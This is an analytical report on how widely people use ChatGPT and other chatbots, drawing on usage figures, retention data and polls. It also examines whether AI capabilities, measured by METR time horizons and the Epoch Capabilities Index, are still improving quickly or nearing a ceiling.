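ChatGPT and similar tools have become routine for a large minority of people. A Pew Research Center survey (2026) found that in February 2026 about a quarter of American adults used an AI chatbot every day, another quarter used one less often, and half did not use one. Many occasional users stop using chatbots, just as many Quest owners stopped using their headsets. But heavy users almost never stop, and a good number of those who leave come back.

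### ChatGPT's user numbers

ChatGPT had more than a million registered users within five days of its release. OpenAI reports weekly active users, meaning people who used ChatGPT at least once in a week.

| Date | Weekly active users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | More than 100 million |
| November 2024 | Almost 350 million |
| July 2025 | More than 700 million |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million |
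| August 2026 | More than 1 billion |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion |
| Early December 2026 | More than 1.2 billion |

The first three figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists. Search Engine Land reported the February figure, and *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, from The News in Data, gives the next two. The Chinese news site DoNews, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, attributes the last figure to a press briefing that Bloomberg covered.

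The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached a billion users about seven months after its target of the end of 2025. IT之家's *消息称OpenAI ChatGPT周活用户即将破10亿，但较预期晚了半年* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to rivals such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which drew users away, and to slower growth after OpenAI released GPT-5, a model many users disliked.

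The published totals fit that account. ChatGPT gained about 44 million weekly users a month between November 2024 and July 2025, about 29 million a month from then until February 2026, and fewer than 20 million a month until August. It then gained 200 million in under two months. The September figure may have included other products, because OpenAI described it as "our collective 1.2B weekly users". By December, though, the company was giving the same figure for ChatGPT itself.

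OpenAI supplies all these numbers, but an outside estimate is close to them. The News in Data cites the research firm Sensor Tower, which put ChatGPT at about 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026, when OpenAI's weekly count was between 900 million and a billion. Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users, far fewer than the 900 million Google announced that month.

Some of ChatGPT's competitors may look more popular than they are because they are built into other products. By Meta's count, Meta AI reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, less than half the time ChatGPT took to reach a billion weekly users. But Meta built its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram, which billions of people already used, whereas most ChatGPT users have to open its own app or website.

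Weekly user counts are a poor measure of how much people use a product, because someone who asks one question a week counts as active. Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each, though heavy users probably pull that average up. They also warn that the user count somewhat exceeds the number of people, since one person may have two accounts or use ChatGPT on two devices without logging in.

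Fewer people pay, but their number has grown faster. OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users in February 2026, and more than 100 million paying users in December. If the December figure includes both groups, paying users grew by about 70 percent while weekly users grew by a third. More than nine in ten weekly users still pay nothing, and they may keep using ChatGPT only while it is free.

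### Do people who try it stay?

Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect* argues that ChatGPT's retention is probably quite low, with many users starting and stopping within a month, and that counting users weekly helps hide this. Research firms that track devices and card payments can test the claim.

Many casual users of AI apps don't keep using them. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) groups American mobile users by how often they use AI apps and follows them from month to month. By April 2026, half of the low-frequency users were dropping off each month, up from 47 percent a few months earlier. Roughly half of the medium-frequency users also fell to low use or stopped each month.

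By contrast, about 68 percent of high-frequency users were still in that group a month later, and almost none had quit. Most of the others had moved down to medium use. The high-frequency group grew from 6.8 to 8.5 percent of the user base between December 2025 and April 2026.

Many people who stopped also came back. Apptopia found that about a quarter of lapsed users returned each month, usually as light users. Among everyone who had ever tried an AI app, the share who were active rose from about 56 percent in December to 59 percent in April. That rise is weak evidence, because Apptopia's figures are not fully consistent. It reports that 9 to 10 percent of people who had never used AI tried it each month, which should have cut the never-users' share from 42 percent to below 30 percent in four months. The share fell only to 40 percent, possibly because new devices joined the panel.

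*State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) reports that ChatGPT keeps about half its desktop users over a full year, while Gemini keeps 25 percent. Moore and Moore work for the AI investor a16z, but the data come from an outside research firm, YipitData. More than half of Quest headsets were out of use after only six months, so ChatGPT's retention is better, though far from universal. The ChatGPT figure might count people who switched from a computer to the phone app as lost.

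Paying customers stay longer. Moore and Moore report that 68 percent of ChatGPT's subscribers remain after 12 months. Earnest Analytics' *AI Series Part 3*, which uses credit card records, found that 89 percent of ChatGPT's subscribers still paid after one quarter and 74 percent after three. Most other AI tools kept only 20 to 40 percent of their paying customers for three quarters. Subscriptions that people forget to cancel should inflate every tool's figures, so they don't easily explain ChatGPT's lead.

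Earnest Analytics also cites Dan McCarthy, a marketing scholar, who found that newer subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans stayed at higher rates than average. Retention among Quest owners had dropped three years in a row.

Other AI products look like fads. OpenAI's Sora app, which makes short videos, had more than 12 million downloads in 2025. Moore and Moore cite an estimate that fewer than 8 percent of its users still used it after 30 days, compared with more than 30 percent for the top consumer apps. They judge that Sora succeeded as a creative tool but not as a social app.

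### Switching between chatbots

Some of ChatGPT's recent losses look like users switching to rival chatbots. In December 2025, visits to ChatGPT's website fell 5.6 percent while visits to Gemini's rose 28 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Apptopia found that ChatGPT's share of Americans' daily chatbot app use fell from 45.3 to 38.1 percent between January and April 2026, while Claude's rose from 1.5 to 13.1 percent. The number of daily users across all the apps rose 3.8 percent from February to April.

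Apptopia's July 2026 brief reports that 86 percent of chatbot users use only one, so a company that gains a user often takes that user from a competitor. In late 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described a similar shift, with overall adoption roughly on trend but people spreading out across more products.

Some figures for chatbot apps as a whole have weakened, however. The number of Americans using one each day fell 1.5 percent in April 2026. In August, Apptopia reported that worldwide downloads of the most popular chatbot apps had fallen for the first time, and in September it reported that yearly growth in daily users had slowed every month of 2026. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84 percent of its American daily users between March and July, before Microsoft merged it with its business app.

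Falling downloads may only mean that most people who want the app already have it. Slower growth in daily users is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that chatbot apps in some markets are running out of people who are easy to win over, even though the number of users is still rising.

### Do users do more with it over time?

*How People Use ChatGPT* has the longest record of what users do after they sign up. Chatterji and colleagues had data on every message sent through ChatGPT's consumer plans since its launch. To find out what the messages were about, they sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted these messages into categories, so no researcher read them. The team checked the model's sorting against human judgments on a public set of conversations. The sample left out business plans, people under 18, users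 who had opted out of model training, and anyone who was not logged in.

The earliest users sent somewhat fewer messages during 2023, but their total began to grow again in late 2024 and by 2025 was higher than ever. This is good evidence of a habit rather than a fad, because the total still counts people who quit as sending zero messages, so it can't rise merely because light users have left.

A cohort's total messages could rise even as people stopped using ChatGPT. If half the cohort quit and the other half sent three times as many messages, the total would rise by 50 percent. Messages per active user did rise in every cohort, which Chatterji and colleagues attribute to better models and to people slowly discovering new uses. Later cohorts used ChatGPT less than earlier ones, as often happens with new products. According to a summary on Slashdot, long-term users' activity had leveled off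 since June 2025. Summer holidays may explain part of that, since people under 26 sent nearly half of adults' messages.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50 percent more messages a day than when they started and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The company sampled 0.1 percent of accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026, and followed them until the end of May. Only accounts opened by the end of November were six months old by then, so the six-month result covers about six weeks of sign-ups.

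Both numbers should be read with caution because OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted people who stopped using ChatGPT. Suppose five people send one message a day and five send three, for an average of two. If the five light users quit and the others keep sending three, the average rises 50 percent, to three, even though nobody is using ChatGPT more.

The number of tasks has a different flaw. OpenAI counts how many of 53 kinds of task a user has ever tried, so the count can never fall. If someone translates one menu and never translates again, translation stays in their count. Counting the tasks each person did in the latest month would be a better test of whether people keep finding reasons to return.

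ChatGPT became less dependent on any single use between July 2024 and July 2025. Writing fell from 36 to 24 percent of messages, while searches for information rose from 14 to 24 percent, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, stayed near 29 percent. Total messages grew more than fivefold that year, so the number of writing messages rose even as their share fell.

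Much of the growth took place outside work:

| Daily messages on consumer plans | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not related to work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
| Related to work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |

Most of the shift came from existing users changing how they used ChatGPT, rather than from new users who used it differently. More recent OpenAI data put the non-work share at 62.7 percent, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). But the split depends heavily on whose conversations researchers collect. In that paper's own sample, drawn from a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share, 61 percent were about work. A different paper with the same main title as Chatterji's, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that 55 to 64 percent of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil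 and Pakistan were personal, and the rest were for work or coursework.

There is less evidence that chatbots have replaced an older habit. Chatterji and colleagues describe them as a very close substitute for web search when people want information, and 42 percent of American adults in Pew's survey used chatbots to search. But Search Engine Land notes that many people then use an ordinary search engine to confirm what a chatbot told them, so ChatGPT has added a step to their searches without replacing the search engine.

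### What people tell pollsters

Surveys don't rely on AI companies to count their own users, but the results depend on how the question is worded. In August 2024, Pew asked American adults whether they had "ever used" a chatbot, and 33 percent said yes. In February 2026, it asked whether they "ever use" one, and 49 percent said yes. Someone who had tried ChatGPT once and given up could truthfully say yes only to the first question, so the 16-point rise probably understates the growth in regular users.

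Other pollsters asked about AI more broadly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers AI use in "personal activities", Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) covers use in the previous week, and YouGov asked whether people had used AI at all and whether they used it regularly.

| Pollster | Date | Any use | Frequent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | November 2025 | 62% | 21% daily |
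| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 49% | 24% daily |
| YouGov | February 2026 | 63% | 23% regularly |
| Ipsos | April 2026 | 50% in the past week | Not given |

The estimates of any use vary by 14 percentage points, but the three estimates of frequent use are close together. In Pew's detailed results, 24 percent of adults used a chatbot at least daily, 10 percent several times a week, and 15 percent less often.

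Growth may have slowed in late 2025. NORC found that daily personal use rose from about 15 percent in April to 19 percent in August and 21 percent in November. The survey had about 1,100 respondents, so the last increase could be sampling error. Among people aged 30 to 44, the share using AI at all for personal purposes fell from 70 to 65 percent between August and November, but that drop could also be sampling error because the subgroup is even smaller.

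Many adults do not use chatbots and do not expect to start soon. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that roughly seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason. About a fifth of non-users thought they were at least somewhat likely to start. If all of them did, and no current users quit, use would rise from 49 to about 60 percent of adults. About three quarters of people aged 65 and over never use a chatbot.

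Not everyone who uses chatbots is enthusiastic about AI. NORC found that 31 percent of daily users expected AI to make society worse over the next 20 years. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30, who use AI more than older adults do, were also more likely to expect it to harm society and themselves. Among chatbot users in Pew's survey, 61 percent thought that chatbots made them more productive, but only 36 percent enjoyed using them a great deal or a fair amount. Many people apparently use chatbots as they use spreadsheets, because they are useful, which is a better sign that chatbots will last than the kind of excitement that sold headsets.

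### Use at work

The polling firm Gallup asks employed Americans how often they use AI in their jobs. Its results, from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), rose throughout the year:

| Share of American workers | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least a few times a year | 40% | 45% | 50% | 52% |
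| A few times a week or more | 19% | 23% | 28% | 30% |
| Daily | 8% | 10% | 13% | 15% |

Daily use grew fastest. In the second quarter of 2025, one in five workers who used AI used it every day, and a year later almost three in ten did. Gallup surveys more than 20,000 workers at a time, so its estimates of these changes are more reliable than those from smaller polls. But five out of six workers overall still don't use AI daily, so AI is not yet routine in most jobs.

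The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use the Real-Time Population Survey to track workers' use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of respondents used it for work in November 2025. Growth was strongest in the latest quarter.

Surveys of companies give much lower numbers. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of American firms used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports a little over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, close to what firms had predicted six months earlier. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent.

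The gap between firms and workers comes partly from the way the Census Bureau counts. It gives a bakery with five employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000, and large firms use AI more. If one company with 110 employees uses AI and nine companies with 10 employees each don't, only 10 percent of the companies use AI, but they employ 55 percent of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but 32 percent when it weighted firms by number of employees. Workers who use a chatbot without telling their employer may account for some of the remaining gap.

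The Census survey also changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A company that used AI only to write advertisements might have answered no before and yes afterward, so the jump at that point is not all growth. Allen avoids the problem by stopping at September 2025, and finds that adoption had grown by 68 percent in a year. The one dip in that period came in the summer of 2025, when use among firms with more than 250 employees fell from about 14 percent to about 12 percent. Later figures for all firms do not show a decline, though some commentators took the dip as the start of one.

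Some employees may use AI only because a manager expects it. According to Gallup, 47 percent of American employees worked for an organization that had adopted AI tools by the second quarter of 2026. But the 716 million work-related messages a day that Chatterji and colleagues reported for June 2025 came only from ChatGPT's consumer plans, not from the plans that companies buy for their staff, so most of them probably came from people who had chosen ChatGPT for themselves.

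### Did 95 percent of company pilots fail?

The best-known evidence against AI at work is a claim that 95 percent of company pilots brought no return. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

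The report's summary applies the 95 percent figure to organizations in one place and to pilots in another, but its detailed results cover only custom or specialized AI tools that companies build or buy for a particular task. About 60 percent of organizations had looked into such tools, 20 percent had run a pilot, and 5 percent had put a tool to successful use. So about one in four organizations that ran a pilot succeeded. Most of the 95 percent had never run a pilot.

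General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better. About 50 percent of organizations had piloted one, and about 40 percent of all organizations had gone on to put one to use.

The definition of success was strict and subjective. A specialized tool counted as a success only if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Companies rarely measure the financial effect of a single piece of software, so a lack of measured profit does not show that a tool was useless. The sample was also small and not random, and 5 percent of 52 organizations is only two or three. NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, which the report presents as part of the solution.

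The study supports the claim that many companies were struggling to put specialized AI tools into regular use in the first half of 2025. That is a problem for the firms selling those tools, but workers could keep using ChatGPT even when their company's pilot failed. The study also found that only about 40 percent of companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, while workers at more than 90 percent of companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs.

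## How fast are AI capabilities improving, and has the pace held?

People could keep using chatbots at work even if the models stopped improving, so the pace of improvement has to be measured separately. The simplest way is to track the best score on one benchmark from year to year, but most benchmarks soon saturate, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that a better model can't score noticeably higher. Very hard benchmarks don't show differences between weaker models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

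Two measures avoid much of this problem. METR, a research nonprofit, estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both show that progress sped up around 2024 and has not slowed since.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. It then averages the times of the successful attempts using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt. If it has no reliable human times for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in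 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR used such estimates for 29 percent of the 228 tasks in its early 2026 collection.

Each model then attempts the tasks several times without human help, and METR checks for cheating. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

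Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the time horizon, p is the model's chance of success, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50 percent. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures.

Suppose a model completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 passes through all three points. For the 15-minute tasks, log 60 − log 15 is about 1.39, and σ(1.39) is about 0.8. The model's time horizon is h, or one hour. If a model released a year later completes half of the four-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours. The horizon has then doubled twice in 12 months, so the doubling time is six months.

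The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon, which is 15 minutes for the first model in this example. Real models can have a much wider gap between their 50 and 80 percent horizons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of just over an hour.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works by itself. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success on a particular 12-hour task may also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from experts whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer, who would need longer than an experienced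 employee who knows the project well.

### Time horizons have doubled faster since 2024

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) covered models released from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR was fairly confident only that it doubled between one and four times a year.

Later estimates show faster improvement. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a post on when AI might match people at most mental work, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated separate rates for 2024 and the first part of 2025. After METR revised its set of tasks, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) put the doubling time at about four months, but warned that several curves fit the revised data equally well and give different forecasts. METR published another update, with much longer tasks, in November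 2026. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9 times |
| ryan_greenblatt | January to August 2025 | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
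| Moss, from METR's revised data | Models measured by early 2026 | About 4 months | 8 times |
| METR's November 2026 update, via Faisal | Recent frontier models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

These rates depend on the starting date, because a trend line that begins in 2019 averages slow early years with fast recent ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, therefore reports one trend from 2019 and another from 2023.

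METR's changes to its tasks could also have affected the estimates. In its early 2026 revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The old and new collections share 155 tasks and some of the same test runs, so *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns against treating their results as independent confirmation. But the new tasks can't be the whole reason for the speed-up, because ryan_greenblatt found a speed-up in 2025, before METR added them.

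The latest change in doubling time, from 4 months to 3.6, is too small to count as a further speed-up, since reasonable changes to the analysis can move the estimate by almost as much. The safest conclusion is that time horizons began doubling faster in 2024 or 2025 and have kept that pace since.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about nine times in under four years. These tasks have checkable results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that require judgment.

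### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* mostly depends on tests that researchers have already run. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit didn't use release dates or compute, so it didn't assume that newer or larger models were better.

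This makes it possible to compare models that nobody has tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models connect them. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0:

- An old model scores 73 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 1, because σ(1) = 0.73.
- A newer model scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark, which must therefore have a difficulty of 2.
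- The newest model has a score only on the hard benchmark, 73 percent. Its capability must be 1 above the difficulty, or 3.

The newest model is therefore two units ahead of the old one, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. With real data, the computer also has to estimate the slopes, which requires many more scores.

These units have no natural meaning. Epoch AI rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons and found that a straight line explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A steady gain in capability thus corresponds to a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals. The best models had gained about 0.55 of the paper's original units a year by late 2025 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which corresponds to a time horizon that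 doubles every four to five months.

A single index score hides differences in what models do well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on an image benchmark, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. New benchmarks may also seem harder than they are because few models have done well on them yet. The index is therefore better for tracking the general pace of progress than for deciding which of two models with similar scores is better at a particular job.

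### The ECI has risen faster too

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. Epoch AI's newsletter described the new record as above the earlier trend.

GPT-5, released in August 2025 with a score of 150, gives a rough baseline for the jump. At 14 points a year from there, the best score would have reached about 168 by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 6 points more than that, so the best score rose about 19 points a year between the two models. Luck could explain part of a record chosen for being high, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days, which makes that less likely.

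The same line reaches about 182 in November 2027. A best score of 182 then would fit the longer trend, even though it would be only 8 points above Claude Fable 5.2, less than the usual gain of 14. A best score still near Claude Fable 5.2's 174 would be much stronger evidence that improvement had slowed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more carefully for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted later results.

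Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. The first prominent reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several steadily accelerating curves also predicted the data well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

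WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so the speed-up may not extend to AI capabilities in general.

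Progress may have sped up further since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

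### Saturation makes the newest estimates uncertain

METR's tasks were meant to outlast ordinary benchmarks, but they have begun to saturate too. The early 2026 collection had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

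To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. For Claude Opus 4.6, it had many shorter tasks but few longer ones. METR calculates the confidence interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and attempts, then refitting the curve that relates task length to success rate. When a sample leaves out some of the hardest tasks, the model appears to fail much less often and its estimated horizon rises sharply, so the interval extends further above the estimate than below it. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

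Testing the model more often on the same tasks would not help much. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result in 83 percent of cases. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in only about 60 percent of cases.

A research note from METR (2026) shows how sensitive the estimate was to failures on short tasks. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Under the formula, a strong model should pass nearly all very short tasks, so a few failures on them flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50 percent at a longer task length.

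The estimate also depends on which tasks are included. Excluding the public tasks, roughly 15 percent of the total, lowers the model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes a few machine learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

Regression to the mean probably affects the task lengths as well. The tasks METR rates as longest probably include some whose lengths it has overestimated by chance. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. METR thinks correcting for errors in task length could cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, though it is very unsure how large the cut would be. At a doubling time of four months, even a 40 percent cut would equal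 only about three months of progress.

In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in its November update raise that limit, but METR had to estimate how long people would take to complete them. In the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The recent doubling time is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon because it draws on many models.

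### The trend survives errors in the human times

Two reanalyses in late 2026 looked at whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty for AI. METR's formula treats every doubling of that time as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty changes with task length. Their version made better predictions about groups of tasks they had left out of the fit.

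They found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly match METR's.

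Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the points almost exactly matched METR's chart. So the chart seems to track models' ability on these tasks well, even where its conversion into minutes is wrong. But they warn that the rise in difficulty with task length could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than a day. A future jump from one week to two might be much easier or harder than earlier doublings.

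*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human completion times. METR averages only successful attempts and treats the result as exact, although some tasks have only a few attempts or no successful ones. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for models' horizons by 14 percent. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many experts fail. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual experts would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

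But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor changes the estimated horizons but not how fast they grow. If three successive models have measured horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, and every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, their true horizons are 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, which still double from each model to the next.

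Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take could distort its doubling rate if they grow with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts. If METR did, the longest tasks would take an ordinary expert longer than it estimates, and horizons would be doubling faster than it reports. If METR overestimated the longest tasks by chance, horizons would be doubling more slowly than it reports.

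### Is there a right scale for capability?

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but a point on a benchmark can represent a large gain in capability or a small one. The same models can therefore appear to improve steadily on the ECI and explosively when measured in hours of human work.

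Lewis's objection weakens claims that capability is growing exponentially, but it does much less to weaken the claim that models are still improving. GPT-5 could complete tasks that GPT-4 could not, whatever scale is used to measure capability. Changing the scale can make a smoothly accelerating curve look straight, but it can't easily remove a sudden break. Epoch AI's best fit had such a break when reasoning models arrived, though smoother curves also fitted well, which leaves some doubt about whether the break was real.

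## Is the measured growth the first half of an S-curve?

The early part of an S-curve looks almost exponential, so someone who expects AI progress to level off can accept every measurement so far. The dispute is about where the ceiling lies, and early data contain very little information about that.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Suppose an exponential curve and a logistic curve both start at 1 and have the same underlying growth rate. When the exponential has reached E, a logistic curve with ceiling K has reached:

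y = KE/(E + K − 1)

| Exponential | Logistic with ceiling 100 | Logistic with ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |

In the first row, one ceiling is ten times the other, but the two readings differ by only 8 percent. Measurements of AI are far less precise than that. The top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 times the bottom.

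Working backward from a reading to the ceiling is even less reliable. Rearranging the formula gives K = y(E − 1)/(E − y). When the exponential E is 10, a reading y of 9.5 implies a ceiling of 171, a reading of 9.9 implies 891, and a reading of 10 implies no ceiling. A measurement error of 5 percent can therefore make a ceiling of 171 look like no ceiling. In practice, forecasters have a harder job, because they must also estimate the growth rate from the same few points.

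METR doesn't fit logistic curves to its data, partly because small differences in the early points can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. It also calls the logistic curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But the lack of a slowdown is evidence only against a nearby ceiling, since the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 has hardly slowed in the first row either.

Even the inflection point is easy to miss. A logistic curve reaches it at half its ceiling, when an exponential fitted to its early growth would be about twice as high. If horizons double every four months, a model at the inflection point is only about four months behind that exponential, and a late release could explain the same gap.

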